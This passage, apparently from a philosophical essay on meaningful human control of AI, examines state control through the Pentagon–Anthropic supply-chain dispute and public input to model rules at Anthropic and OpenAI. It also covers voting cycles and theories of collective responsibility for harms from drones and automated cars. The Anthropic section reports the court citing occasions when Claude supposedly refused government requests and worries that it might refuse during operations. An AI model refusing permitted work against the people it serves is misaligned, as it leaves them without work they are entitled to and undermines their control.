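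The Act should prevent cases like the one in Key Largo, where a driver accepted responsibility for a car whose limits he didn't understand. The British scheme gives that responsibility to the company that is best placed to understand those limits. But it can't make anyone at the company understand the car, and the company's legal responsibility for the driving doesn't show that the state controls the car. State control depends on whether the cars would drive differently if ministers changed the safety principles, and on whether regulators would notice if the cars' driving stayed the same.

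### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In a 2026 dispute with the AI developer Anthropic, the US Department of Defense was both a customer and an arm of the state with legal powers over its supplier. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that the department wanted Anthropic's model Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Negotiations failed, and on 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk, which allowed the department to exclude its products from defence contracts.

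Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In August, a court in California ruled that his use of one law was invalid and that it unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld his use of the other law by two votes to one. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, explains that this second law didn't require malicious intent on Anthropic's part. The judges thought it reasonable for the department to worry that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and get people killed.

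The case isn't over. Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider its decision, arguing that it exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026). On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

The courts had to decide whether the designation was lawful, not who controlled Claude. The speed-limit test gives a fairly clear answer to the second question for the two disputed uses. If the department decided it wanted mass surveillance, it could use Claude for this within Anthropic's terms only if Anthropic dropped its objection. Anthropic's reasons therefore determined whether these uses were available. For uses that both accepted, the department could direct Claude much as any customer could.

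It also matters whether the company's reasons take effect through a contract or through training. A contract restricts the department, but the model might still do what the contract forbids if someone asked, whereas training restricts the model itself. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says that the court cited occasions when Claude had supposedly refused the government's requests, although Anthropic later resolved these problems. If so, the government's complaints changed the model's behavior, but only because the company acted on them.

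The government had also claimed that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment, but abandoned this claim. The court considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. If the company can't alter a copy already in use, the copy still reflects the company's past decisions but not its new ones. An update would restore the company's influence, so the state's control depends partly on whether the state can refuse updates.

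Excluding Anthropic lets the department decide what its forces and contractors may use, but it also ends whatever influence the department had over what Claude does for them. The threat of exclusion could still affect other suppliers. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that the ruling could discourage developers from adopting safeguards. If a company removed a safeguard because it feared exclusion, its system would follow the state's reasons more closely, whether or not those reasons were good.

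A ranking by proximity can't settle this dispute, because both sides were defending general policies. The government can argue that it answers to voters and courts, and that a private company shouldn't decide how an army operates. Anthropic can argue that a lawful use may still be wrong, and that a supplier needn't take part in it. If a supplier knows that its model isn't reliable enough to choose targets, but the army doesn't know this, the supplier's refusal may also prevent the gap between programmers and commanders that tracing is meant to rule out. But this justifies the refusal only while the model is unreliable, and the state should be able to check whether it is.

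### Who in a government could understand the system?

An engineer at the company might satisfy the single-person reading of tracing, but she doesn't act for the state. If the state is to be a controller in its own right, the person who satisfies tracing has to be one of its officials, or else its organisation has to satisfy the group-agent reading. There are several candidates:

| Candidate | What they can understand | What they usually answer for |
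|---|---|---|
| Commander or official who uses the system | How it behaves in their own work | A particular use of it |
| Government testing office | How it performs in the office's tests | The test results |
| Regulator | What inspections and the company's reports reveal | The permission to operate |
| Minister | What advisers explain | The policy as a whole |

The minister most clearly accepts responsibility but probably understands the system least. The testers may understand it best, but they could easily see its use as someone else's decision. If the minister buys the system on the company's assurances without hearing the testers' doubts, the government has the same gap between understanding and responsibility that exists between programmers and commanders.

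The testing office would be the best candidate if it could also block a purchase or suspend a system. It would then have to answer for allowing a system to be used, and it would have a reason to learn what it didn't know. It would also need to run enough tests. Suppose it runs 300 trials of a targeting system without an error. If the true error rate were 1 per cent, this would happen only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049), so the office can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. To be as confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, it would need about 3,000 trials without an error.

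Even 3,000 trials show only how the system performs in the conditions that the office tested. If the company supplies all the test scenes, the office may make the same mistake as the people who trusted the wolf classifier. The office needs to design some test scenes itself and learn from the company where the system is likely to fail. A regulator that relies on the company's safety data also needs the power to inspect the original records.

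Writers on the oversight of autonomous weapons distinguish three layers of control. The technical layer limits what the machine can do. The second is the people and organisations that use it, with their training and procedures. The third is governance, in which institutions outside the chain of command can demand an explanation. A parliamentary committee could be part of this layer, since it can ask the minister what the testers found and whether anyone acted on it without knowing how the targeting software works. If the minister can't answer, the committee learns that the government's knowledge isn't reaching the person who accepts responsibility.

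Even a state with its own experts can lose its understanding of an AI system when the supplier updates it, because soldiers are then using a version that the state's testers have not examined. To prevent this, the contract could let the army keep the old version until the testing office has examined the new one. If the update repairs a dangerous fault, someone would also need the authority to suspend the old version in the meantime.

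## Can a society be a controller?

A state that loses its understanding of an AI system has testers, ministers and parliamentary committees who can try to restore that understanding, but a society does not. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio list societies separately from states as possible controllers, so they presumably mean the people who live together under a state. Those people have no board, no officers and no decision procedure of their own. When they vote, they use the state's procedure. It is therefore unclear what it would mean for a car or a chatbot to respond to *society's* reasons, or who would notice if it stopped doing so.

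### Laws, habits and opinions

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think an automated car should obey all the traffic rules that society has set through the public authority, but only those unwritten conventions that reflect a relevant interest of road users. For example, drivers in two merging lanes often take turns, which helps everyone. In some towns, drivers may just as commonly keep going when a pedestrian hesitates at a crossing, but that habit helps drivers and disadvantages pedestrians. In practice, the car's designers will probably decide which conventions it should follow.

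"Society's reasons" can therefore mean at least three things:

- the laws that a state makes on society's behalf;
- the unwritten norms that people share;
- people's opinions, combined into a single answer.

A society's laws, common practices and preferences can conflict. The law might allow 50 km/h on a street where most drivers do 60 and most residents would like 30. A car that tracks the law will stay at 50 until the legislature changes the limit, however much public opinion shifts. The car then tracks the state's reasons, and tracks society's only as far as the state responds to society.

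A car could learn norms by watching other drivers, and would then adapt when their habits changed. But a habit isn't always a norm. Many people speed without thinking it wrong to keep to the limit, whereas people who take turns at a merge expect others to do the same and mind when they don't. A car that copies whatever is common would be right only where the common habit is also a norm, much as the wolf classifier was right only where the wolves stood in snow. If nine cars in ten were automated, they would mostly be copying one another, and their "convention" could change even if human conventions stayed the same.

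### Three groups and three policies

Opinions look easier to track because we can count them. Imagine a town that has to choose how automated cars should treat its side streets:

- **A:** drive through slowly
- **B:** keep to the main roads
- **C:** drive through at the normal limit

Three groups of equal size live there, and they rank the policies differently:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
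|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | A | B | C |
| People with bedrooms facing the street | B | C | A |
| Commuters | C | A | B |

The second group may look odd, but they want no cars outside their windows, and if cars must come, they want them gone quickly.

Parents and commuters prefer A to B. Parents and people with street-facing bedrooms prefer B to C. Commuters and people with street-facing bedrooms prefer C to A. Each policy therefore loses to another by two groups to one, although every group's ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century. It arises from people's rankings of options, whereas the related discursive dilemma arises from their judgements on connected questions.

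Cars that followed the majority would never settle on one way of driving. While they drove slowly, two-thirds of the town would prefer them to drive at the limit. Once they did that, two-thirds would prefer them to keep to the main roads, and after that, two-thirds would prefer them to drive slowly again. The cars' behaviour would keep changing although nobody's reasons had changed, so it wouldn't track those reasons.

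A council could end this by voting in a fixed order, but the order would determine the result. If it first votes between A and B and then puts the winner against C, the town gets C. If it starts with B and C, the town gets A, and if it starts with C and A, the town gets B. Awarding two points for a first choice and one for a second doesn't help, because all three policies tie. If 34 of every 100 people were parents and 33 were in each of the other groups, A would win with 101 points to B's 100 and C's 99, but 66 of every 100 people would still prefer C to A.

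Cycles like this aren't inevitable. If the town were choosing only a speed, and everyone preferred speeds closer to their own ideal, the middle person's ideal would beat or tie with every alternative. People may also agree. But designers who want a system to follow society need a rule for handling disagreement. Society doesn't supply one, so the system tracks whatever the designers' rule produces.

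### From one operator to the public

The computer scientist Iyad Rahwan proposed in *Society-in-the-Loop* (2018) that the public should supervise algorithms much as a person supervises a machine. He argued that when an algorithm affects many people with conflicting interests, they need to agree on the trade-offs in a kind of social contract and then have ways to check that the algorithm follows the agreed terms. This requires the public to have lasting influence, which a single poll doesn't give.

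Rahwan and his colleagues also ran the Moral Machine, a website where visitors chose whom an automated car should spare in an unavoidable crash. By 2018 they had collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors generally preferred to spare the young over the old. A German government commission had rejected distinctions by age in such cases in 2017, so a car that tracked the visitors' opinions would have broken the commission's rule. The visitors were self-selected, and they never had a system they could change. The researchers presented the results as information for policy-makers, not as software for a car.

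Anthropic went further in 2023, when it trained a small language model on principles from the public. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it recruited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The researchers turned the rules with broad support into a constitution, which overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. They trained one model on each constitution. The two models performed about equally well in language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias.

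This comes closer to a proper test of tracking than most such work, because the researchers changed the content of the rules and looked for a change in behaviour. But it doesn't show that the model tracked the public, because nobody went back to the participants a year later to check whether their views had changed and to retrain the model if they had. Anthropic did add one principle from the experiment, about disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models in 2024. The participants could influence a product this way, but only because Anthropic chose to use what they had said.

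### What OpenAI did with a thousand people's rankings

OpenAI has worked on public input for longer. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. All the survey participants could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Each looked at 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each request, and explained the ranking. They didn't read the Model Spec itself.

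OpenAI compared these rankings with the Spec by having a model rank the same answers according to it. The participants agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed with it most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent figure measures only agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had earlier been trained on data about human preferences, which probably affected how it read the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect what the model had learned about people's preferences rather than their support for OpenAI's rules.

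The rankings then went through several more steps before they could affect a chatbot. In one version of the process, a model looked for disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec, and kept those that improved the match with the participants. In another, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. The researcher noticed that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated version missed. OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided which proposals to adopt, and nobody checked the final wording with the participants.

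OpenAI adopted some changes. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a secondary summary, OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It declined to allow more tailored political content because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale, and it put off a decision on erotica for adults.

OpenAI had a sensible reason for caution. Participants had compared the answers to one request at a time, and an answer that seems harmless in one conversation may be harmful when repeated in a million. But OpenAI still overruled the public. If participants had ranked the answers differently, the Spec would have changed only where OpenAI's reviewers agreed. OpenAI also says that it is less likely to adopt changes to higher-priority rules. The public therefore has the most influence over defaults, which customers and users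 can often change already, and the least over the rules that nobody outside OpenAI can change.

Even a change to the Spec doesn't change a model by itself. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Spec a "north star" and says that OpenAI keeps adjusting its systems to bring them closer to it. To find out whether her ranking had made any difference, a participant would have to follow it through the proposal, the review, the new wording and the training.

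### How to add up a crowd

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) returned to the same survey to find out why people had preferred some answers to others. Participants had rated criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. After cleaning, the data contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests.

The researchers scored an answer by adding up the criteria it met. Each criterion counted for its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who had rated it. This rule could be called "what the public wants", but so could using the average alone or the sum of the ratings, and each gives different weights. Suppose one participant writes a criterion and gives it 10, and 16 participants give another an average of 6. Under the researchers' rule, the first counts for 10 and the second for 12, because the fourth root of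 16 is 2. They would count for 10 and 6 if only the average mattered, and for 10 and 96 if the ratings were summed.

To test the scores, the researchers showed new answers to 982 people, of whom 685 had taken part in the first study. When two answers had different scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The scores predicted the group's average ordering better, matching it for about three-quarters of the pairs.

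Some criteria contradicted one another. For example, some participants wanted a response about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy to give both sides of the argument, while others wanted it to take a clear stance. The researchers also produced a shorter list of up to four compatible criteria for each request, and for this one they kept the pros and cons and dropped the stance. The shorter list gives a model a consistent target but leaves out the people who disagreed. Hitzig and colleagues say that these lists often reflect the biases of the dominant views among their participants, and that there may be "no single stable target" where opinion is split.

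They offer the method mainly for research and diagnosis, and report no change to a model as a result. The 685 people who came back helped to test the scoring, but they didn't get to say whether OpenAI had made the changes to the Spec that they wanted. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is still investing in ways to collect public feedback, partly to keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. So the public can expect to be consulted again. But OpenAI decides when to ask, whom to ask and what to do with the answers, and repeated consultation doesn't give the public control if it can't start the process itself.

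### Can a crowd have an obligation?

A better process might let people change a system whenever they liked, but a controller must also meet the tracing criterion. Some members of a society understand any given AI system, and some of them may expect blame for it, but that shows only that those individuals might be controllers. Unlike a well-run hospital, a society has no reporting lines to take what they know to people who can act on it, so it doesn't fit the group-agent reading either.

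Gunnar Björnsson's *Collective Responsibility and Collective Obligations Without Collective Moral Agents* (2020) might help here. It argues that people can share an obligation even if they don't form an agent. Very roughly, they ought together to bring something about if all of them caring as much as morality requires would, in the normal way, lead to it.

Suppose a town has 200 households but no residents' association, so nobody can decide for all of them. Delivery robots keep stopping across the pavement, and a woman in a wheelchair has to go round them into the road. The company will change the robots' routes once 50 households complain, so no household can solve the problem alone. But if the households cared about her as they should, at least 50 would complain. On Björnsson's account, they share an obligation to get the robots moved.

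Other philosophers, including Stephanie Collins, think that only a group with a decision procedure can have an obligation of its own. In their view, each resident has a duty to do her part towards a joint solution, such as writing a letter and asking the neighbours to do the same, but the 200 households have no duty as a group. The two sides would give a resident much the same advice.

Even if Björnsson is right, the households don't control the robots. A driver whose brakes have failed ought to get them repaired because she *can't* control the car. Similarly, the households can have an obligation to bring the robots under control without controlling them. If 160 households each assume the others will write, only 40 do, and the robots stay where they are. The residents might form an association that collects complaints and negotiates with the company. The association could become a controller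 in time, but it would be an organised group rather than society.

It seems better to treat society as a source of reasons rather than a controller. The two are easy to confuse because "tracking" sounds like obedience. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven introduce tracking by comparing it to a thermometer that follows the temperature of a room and an investment fund that follows the stock exchange, but neither the room nor the stock exchange is in control. Similarly, a chatbot's answers could change with every change in public opinion, and the public still wouldn't be in control unless some people understood the connection and could answer for it.

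People can influence a system together without anyone understanding all of it, as customers do when they stop buying a product. A defender of society as a controller could argue that this shows the importance of tracing is overstated. But influence of this kind does not enable anyone to foresee and prevent harm, which is the purpose of tracing.

### Whose society?

Society as a whole may also be the wrong group to ask. If 950 people in 1,000 walk past the robots without trouble, a survey of the town will show that the robots are popular. The woman in the wheelchair has more at stake than most of the others, but her answer has the same weight as theirs in the average.

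People subject to a system can lose control even if they never controlled the machine itself. A cyclist at a junction often looks a driver in the eye before crossing, and waits if the driver hasn't seen her. When software is driving, she learns nothing from eye contact with the passenger. Similarly, when an AI system assesses a job interview, the applicant no longer knows what makes a good impression. The cyclist needs a signal that the car has detected her, and the applicant needs to know what the system assesses and how to challenge the result, but neither needs to operate the system.

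Being affected by a system doesn't make someone competent to control it, though. A patient has a lot at stake in software that reads her X-ray, but without medical training she can't tell whether it has read the image correctly. She could reasonably ask that the system respond to her interests, that a doctor be able to overrule it, and that she be able to demand a second opinion. The doctor might then satisfy the tracing criterion, while many of the reasons the system should track come from the patient.

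The same distinction applies to public input. Someone who ranks a chatbot's answers in a survey may be judging only as a user, but other people may bear the consequences. OpenAI gives the example of participants who assessed erotica without having to consider children's safety. A larger sample wouldn't correct this if every participant answered only as a user. The designers would have to find out who else the system affects and give those people a way to object after the survey has closed.

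## Who is responsible when control is collective?

A person harmed by an AI system needs to know whom to hold responsible. If a company controls the system, she may know the company's name but still not know which of its employees ought to explain what happened, whether any of them deserves blame, or who will pay for her injuries.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands* in 1980. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for its results. Thompson thought we should look at what each official contributed and knew. If we blame the person at the top instead, we may blame a minister for something a junior official did in her name without her knowledge. If we blame the whole department, we treat an official who fought the policy the same as one who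 pushed it through.

The same problem can arise at a company that delivers parcels by drone. A committee of five approves the software that flies the drones, and one operator watches 30 of them. A month after the approval, in a strong gust beside a tower block, a drone loses its position, falls and injures a cyclist. The operator gets a warning four seconds before it falls.

### Four responsibility gaps

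Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the responsibility gap is really a set of at least four connected gaps, with organisational as well as technical causes:

- *Culpability:* nobody can fairly be blamed for the harm.
- *Moral accountability:* people can't explain their own conduct to others, because an AI system shaped what they did.
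- *Public accountability:* citizens can't get an explanation of what public bodies do with AI.
- *Active responsibility:* the people who design and use a system aren't aware, able or motivated enough to prevent harm.

Corporate responsibility, where the company itself is responsible, would help most with the culpability gap. If the drone company is fit to be held responsible, the cyclist can blame it even when no employee did anything wrong.

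Corporate responsibility does less for moral accountability. The company can explain why it released the software, but the operator may still be unable to explain why she trusted a screen that showed the drone flying steadily. If the drones carry medicines for a city council, corporate responsibility also gives citizens someone to question, but they still won't get an explanation if the council's contract lets the company keep its test results secret.

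Blaming the company after a crash comes too late to close the active responsibility gap. It may widen the gap if employees take "the company is responsible" to mean that somebody else is checking. The company can narrow the gap only by giving particular people the duty to prevent accidents, and the time and power to do so.

### Five votes for an unsafe release

All five members of the committee that approved the drone software had read a test report warning that the drones lose their position in gusts near tall buildings. All five voted for release, though three votes would have been enough.

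If any one of the five had voted against the release, the result would have been four to one, and the company would still have released the software. We often test whether someone caused a harm by asking whether it would have happened without her. On that test, none of the five caused the release, even though they alone decided on it.

Under this test, members of a committee could even escape responsibility for a bad decision by winning more support for it. If the vote had been three to two, each of the three supporters would have made a difference, so all three could be responsible. If they then persuaded the two opponents to join them, no single vote would make a difference.

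Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, distinguishes two ways in which several people can cause one harm. In *overdetermination*, what each person does is enough by itself but isn't needed, as when two assassins each fire a fatal shot at the same moment. In *joint causation*, what each person does is needed but isn't enough, as when it takes both bullets to kill. The unanimous committee fits neither definition:

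| Voting rule and result | Is one yes vote enough? | Is each yes vote needed? |
|---|---|---|
| One vote suffices, five vote yes | Yes | No |
| Three votes suffice, three vote yes | No | Yes |
| Three votes suffice, five vote yes | No | No |

Kiener thinks people can be responsible in cases of overdetermination and in cases of joint causation. It would be odd to excuse the unanimous committee just because its votes fall between the two.

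Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees study what they call *responsibility voids*, outcomes of a group's decision for which no individual member is responsible. They use a test from legal theory that handles this case. Under this test, a vote counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of votes that was sufficient for the result, even if the result would have been the same without it. Any three of the five votes were enough for release. Each member's vote belongs to six of the ten possible sets of three, and none of those six would have been enough without it, so all five votes count as causes.

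Causing a harm isn't sufficient for responsibility, so Braham and van Hees also ask whether the person could have done something that would have made her less likely to contribute to it. Each of the five members could have done so by voting no, so all five can be responsible and the unanimous vote doesn't create a responsibility void.

Voids can still arise for other reasons. If a supplier had faked the wind tests, the members might have had no way of knowing that the software was unsafe. A void could also arise at the carmaker whose three directors vote separately on whether an update is safe in rain and whether rain is permitted. The directors might all weigh the evidence carefully and still release a dangerous update that most of them oppose, in which case we may have nothing to blame them for.

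A committee member can also do more than vote. To defeat the drone release, a member had to persuade two colleagues, and she might have done so by reading the warning aloud or asking for another week of tests. The fact that her own vote wouldn't have changed the result therefore doesn't show that she was powerless to change it.

### Blaming the company, or the companies

Philosophers who believe in corporate responsibility hold that a company's responsibility need not equal the sum of its members' responsibilities. This view helps most when no one would otherwise be responsible. The carmaker, for example, can be responsible for a procedure that turned three careful answers into a dangerous release. The company's responsibility also continues after the people involved leave, so the drone company still owes the cyclist an explanation and compensation even if all five committee members have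 gone.

If we held only the company responsible for the unanimous committee's decision, it could pay a fine and apologise while the five people who ignored the test report kept their jobs. List and Pettit don't intend this, since they think that members can be responsible as well as the group. But we can't infer from the company's responsibility which members are also responsible, or how far. We need a separate account of individual responsibility, and people who are satisfied with a corporate apology may never look for one.

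Corporate responsibility gives the operator some protection, because the cyclist has a claim against the company without having to prove that the operator did anything wrong. But the company has a reason to remove that protection by blaming the operator, and it can say that she failed to land the drone as its procedures required.

Isaac Taylor uses the idea of group agency to argue that, in the case of autonomous weapons, groups can sometimes be responsible when no individual is. These groups include the organisations that develop the weapons. His argument is useful because the debate tends to concentrate on commanders and programmers, although a manufacturer decides what to build, how to test it and what to tell the army.

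However, several organisations may be involved in making one weapon. Suppose one company trains a target-recognition system that works reliably below 300 metres, and another builds an aircraft that usually flies at 500 metres. Both deliver exactly what the army ordered, and nobody compares the two figures. No single organisation includes both companies and the army, so there is no larger group agent to blame for the whole weapon. Each of the three can blame the other two, just as employees can blame their company. The army is probably the best candidate for responsibility, because it ordered both parts and was the only one that could have checked whether they worked together.

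### Joint responsibility without a group agent

The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) thinks that only human beings bear moral responsibility, but that they can bear it together. Roughly, people perform a *joint action* when they share an aim, which each has only because the others have it too, and each does her part in the correct belief that together they will achieve it. Each person is then individually responsible for her own part and jointly responsible with the others for the outcome.

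His example is a drone strike. A soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb. A drone films the man from several angles, analysts study the pictures and conclude that the soldier is right, a commander gives the order, and an operator fires. The analysts only supply knowledge and the operator only acts on it, but they are jointly responsible for the killing, along with the soldier and the commander. On this account, the fifth committee member at the drone company can't excuse herself by pointing to the other four. She helped bring about a release that all five wanted, so it doesn't matter whether her vote was needed.

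Miller separates this moral responsibility from *institutional* responsibility, which people have because of their jobs. An army might make the commander alone institutionally responsible for the strike. Institutions can also redesign people's roles to create responsibilities that nobody had before, which Miller sees as a way to close responsibility gaps.

Miller even accepts that a military unit might be criminally liable for a harm its members produced together, including by failing to act. But he bases the unit's liability on the joint responsibility of its members, whereas List and Pettit think the group can itself be responsible. Miller would allow different punishments for different members, so that, other things being equal, a commander would face a heavier one than her subordinates.

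Of these theories, this one makes it hardest for individuals to avoid responsibility, because holding a unit responsible means holding its members responsible. A low-ranking operator's responsibility depends on the weapon. Miller doesn't think that orders remove a subordinate's responsibility, because an operator freely chooses to fire and shouldn't do so if the attack is unlawful. However, some weapons might select and attack a target so fast that an operator could press the override button but couldn't make an informed decision about whether to press it. In that case, he holds the commanders who decided to deploy the weapon responsible. By the same reasoning, the drone committee would bear much more responsibility than an operator with a four-second warning.

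Joint responsibility is harder to apply when people don't know what their colleagues are doing. Suppose the drone company's mapping team leaves a new tower off its map, and its weather team raises the wind limit for flying. Neither team knows about the other's change, and each change is safe by itself, but together they cause a crash. Everyone at the company shares the general aim of delivering parcels, including the payroll staff, so if that aim is enough for joint responsibility, far too many people are responsible for the crash. If joint responsibility requires a more specific aim, such as flying near that tower in that wind, nobody is jointly responsible, because nobody had that aim. Miller's best reply would probably be that the company should have given someone the job of comparing such changes. The people who failed to create that job could then be jointly responsible for that failure.

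### Collective blame and individual burdens

Some philosophers combine the two approaches in a proposal for military systems. They would blame the collective itself but let some of the consequences fall on its members. The collective is responsible for whatever is under its *oversight control*, which is like an editor's control over a magazine. An editor may not check every word, but if she has done her job properly, she is accountable for what she left in as well as what she changed.

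This proposal limits the collective to people who take part in the decision, or who could stop it through their role and don't. A cook on a military base isn't a member of the collective that decided to deploy a weapon there. A committee member who votes against the weapon is still part of that collective unless she leaves the committee and does what she can to oppose the decision from outside. That seems too harsh, because it gives dissenters a reason to leave, and a dissenter who stays may be the only person on the committee who will insist on another safety test.

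The proposal also treats the weapon as a possible member of the collective, because the weapon can contribute to a decision and carry it out. Nobody can blame the weapon individually, but its programmers might have to change it as part of the collective's duty to improve. If an army released a weapon with no oversight, the collective would not be controlling it. The proposal's defenders compare this to a commander who releases trained attack dogs and then ignores them. He is responsible for what they do because he released them.

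Individuals may find it easier to escape blame under this proposal than on Miller's account. When nobody can trace an outcome to any one person, only the collective is blameworthy, so a careless officer will want investigators to believe that the outcome can't be traced. The proposal also lets us blame individuals when we can trace their conduct, but whether we can depends largely on how well the army keeps records.

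Soldiers who knew nothing of a decision and couldn't have stopped it are outside the collective, but they join it if they carry the decision out. A private who launches a weapon on orders might therefore share the burdens of a choice that senior officers made without her.

### Answering without being at fault

Kiener thinks that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, not a gap. He understands responsibility as *answerability*: it makes sense to ask a person for the reasons that justify what she did, and sometimes she owes an answer. In his view, two things are enough to make someone answerable for a harm:

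1. She caused it.
2. She already had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm.

She doesn't have to be at fault, which is why Kiener calls the responsibility *strict*. His main example, taken from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who does everything right but, through bad luck, runs over a child. It would be appalling if he told the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and of the care he took, even if that account shows that he isn't to blame.

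Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If I have a reason to take my children to the beach today but don't, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. Similarly, the driver's reason to protect pedestrians becomes a reason to answer to the parents.

David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and that the driver's judgement was sound. As Baum and colleagues explain, Kiener replies that the driver had an earlier chance to respond to the reasons against hitting anyone, by taking precautions. The same reply would apply to someone who carefully sets the limits of an AI agent that later causes harm in a way she couldn't have foreseen.

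In one of Kiener's cases, Carol designs software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan owns the car and has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip poorly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan are both answerable for it, though neither was negligent. Kiener denies that responsibility is like a pie, in which each extra person leaves a smaller slice for the others. A smaller contribution may weaken someone's obligation to answer, but it doesn't remove it.

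Strict answerability makes it hard for individuals to avoid responsibility, because the presence of other contributors is no excuse. But it still faces the problem about causation. If causing something requires making a difference to it, no single member of the unanimous committee caused the release. Under Braham and van Hees's test, all five did, so each owes the cyclist an answer.

The drone operator also had a duty to guard against crashes. If failing to stop this one counts as contributing to it, she is answerable too. Being answerable could help her, because she can explain that the warning came four seconds before the drone fell and that she needs about ten to find a safe place to land. This clears her and raises the question of who approved such a late warning. But the public may mistake her explanation for a confession, and if the company sends her alone to apologise, they may treat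 her as the culprit whatever she says.

Kiener's remarks about degrees of responsibility suggest a partial remedy. He thinks it may be right to approach those with more responsibility first, so the cyclist should question the committee before the operator. Otherwise, an abundance of responsibility could leave the cyclist with many explanations but no repairs. Baum and colleagues leave compensation as a separate question, because finding who must explain a harm doesn't settle who must pay for it.

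### Matching responsibility to control

None of these theories reliably protects the operator unless we also ask what she was able to do. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) adopt Flemisch and colleagues' rule that a person's responsibility should not exceed her authority, and her authority should not exceed her ability. Ability includes time, tools and information as well as skill. They adopt it so that people in a system don't become scapegoats for whatever goes wrong.

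Applied to the drone company, the rule gives different people different things to answer for:

| Person | Ability | Authority | What the rule lets us blame her for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Gets four seconds' warning but needs ten | May land any drone | Very little in this crash |
| Safety engineer | Understands the problem with gusts | May advise the committee | Failing to warn clearly |
| Committee member | Has read the test report | May vote and argue against release | Supporting the release |
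| Chief executive | Has never asked about the tests | May overrule the committee | Unclear |

The operator has the authority to land the drone but not the ability to do it in time. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give a similar example in which an employer uses AI to score job interviews. A manager has the final word on whom to hire but signs off on the system's recommendations without looking into them, so her formal authority doesn't give her real control.

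Even if the chief executive's responsibility can't exceed her ability, we can still hold her responsible for making sure that nobody told her about test results, because she was able to ask. We can trace a crash back to a driver's decision to drink in the same way. The rule therefore need not reward her for staying ignorant. It also implies that, before the next release, she should either learn about the tests or give up the power to overrule people who understand them.

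Another weakness is that the rule sets only upper limits, so a company in which nobody was responsible for anything would satisfy it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues fix this by adding that people who exercise more control should carry more responsibility. The committee then can't transfer its share of responsibility to the operator by writing her a stricter job description.

The rule seems to conflict with strict answerability, because the lorry driver could not have avoided the child. The two are compatible if the rule limits blame and punishment but not the duty to explain. The operator may owe the cyclist an explanation of those four seconds without deserving even a reprimand.

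To apply the rule after an accident, investigators need to know who decided what. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend recording the human decisions about a system's design, its use and the policies for it, so that people can trace any consequence back to the choices that led to it. The system probably logs the operator's every click automatically, while the committee's discussion may leave only the word "approved". Investigators who have only these records will learn much more about the operator, the least powerful person involved, than about the committee.

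### Who pays when the company is fined?

Suppose a court fines the drone company €60 million and its shareholders bear the whole cost. With 30 million shares, they lose €2 a share, so a pension fund with 500,000 shares loses €1 million. An investor who made money while the company saved on testing, then sold her shares the day before the crash, loses nothing, and the buyer bears the loss. If the company cuts jobs or raises its prices instead, the loss falls on employees and customers, and the five committee members may lose less than any of them.

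Hardly any of these people deserve punishment. Defenders of the military proposal reply that we should distinguish a punishment from the burdens it causes. When a court sends a murderer to prison, his children may lose the family's only income. They don't deserve this, but we don't conclude that nobody should go to prison. By the same reasoning, burdens on innocent people can't by themselves discredit collective punishment.

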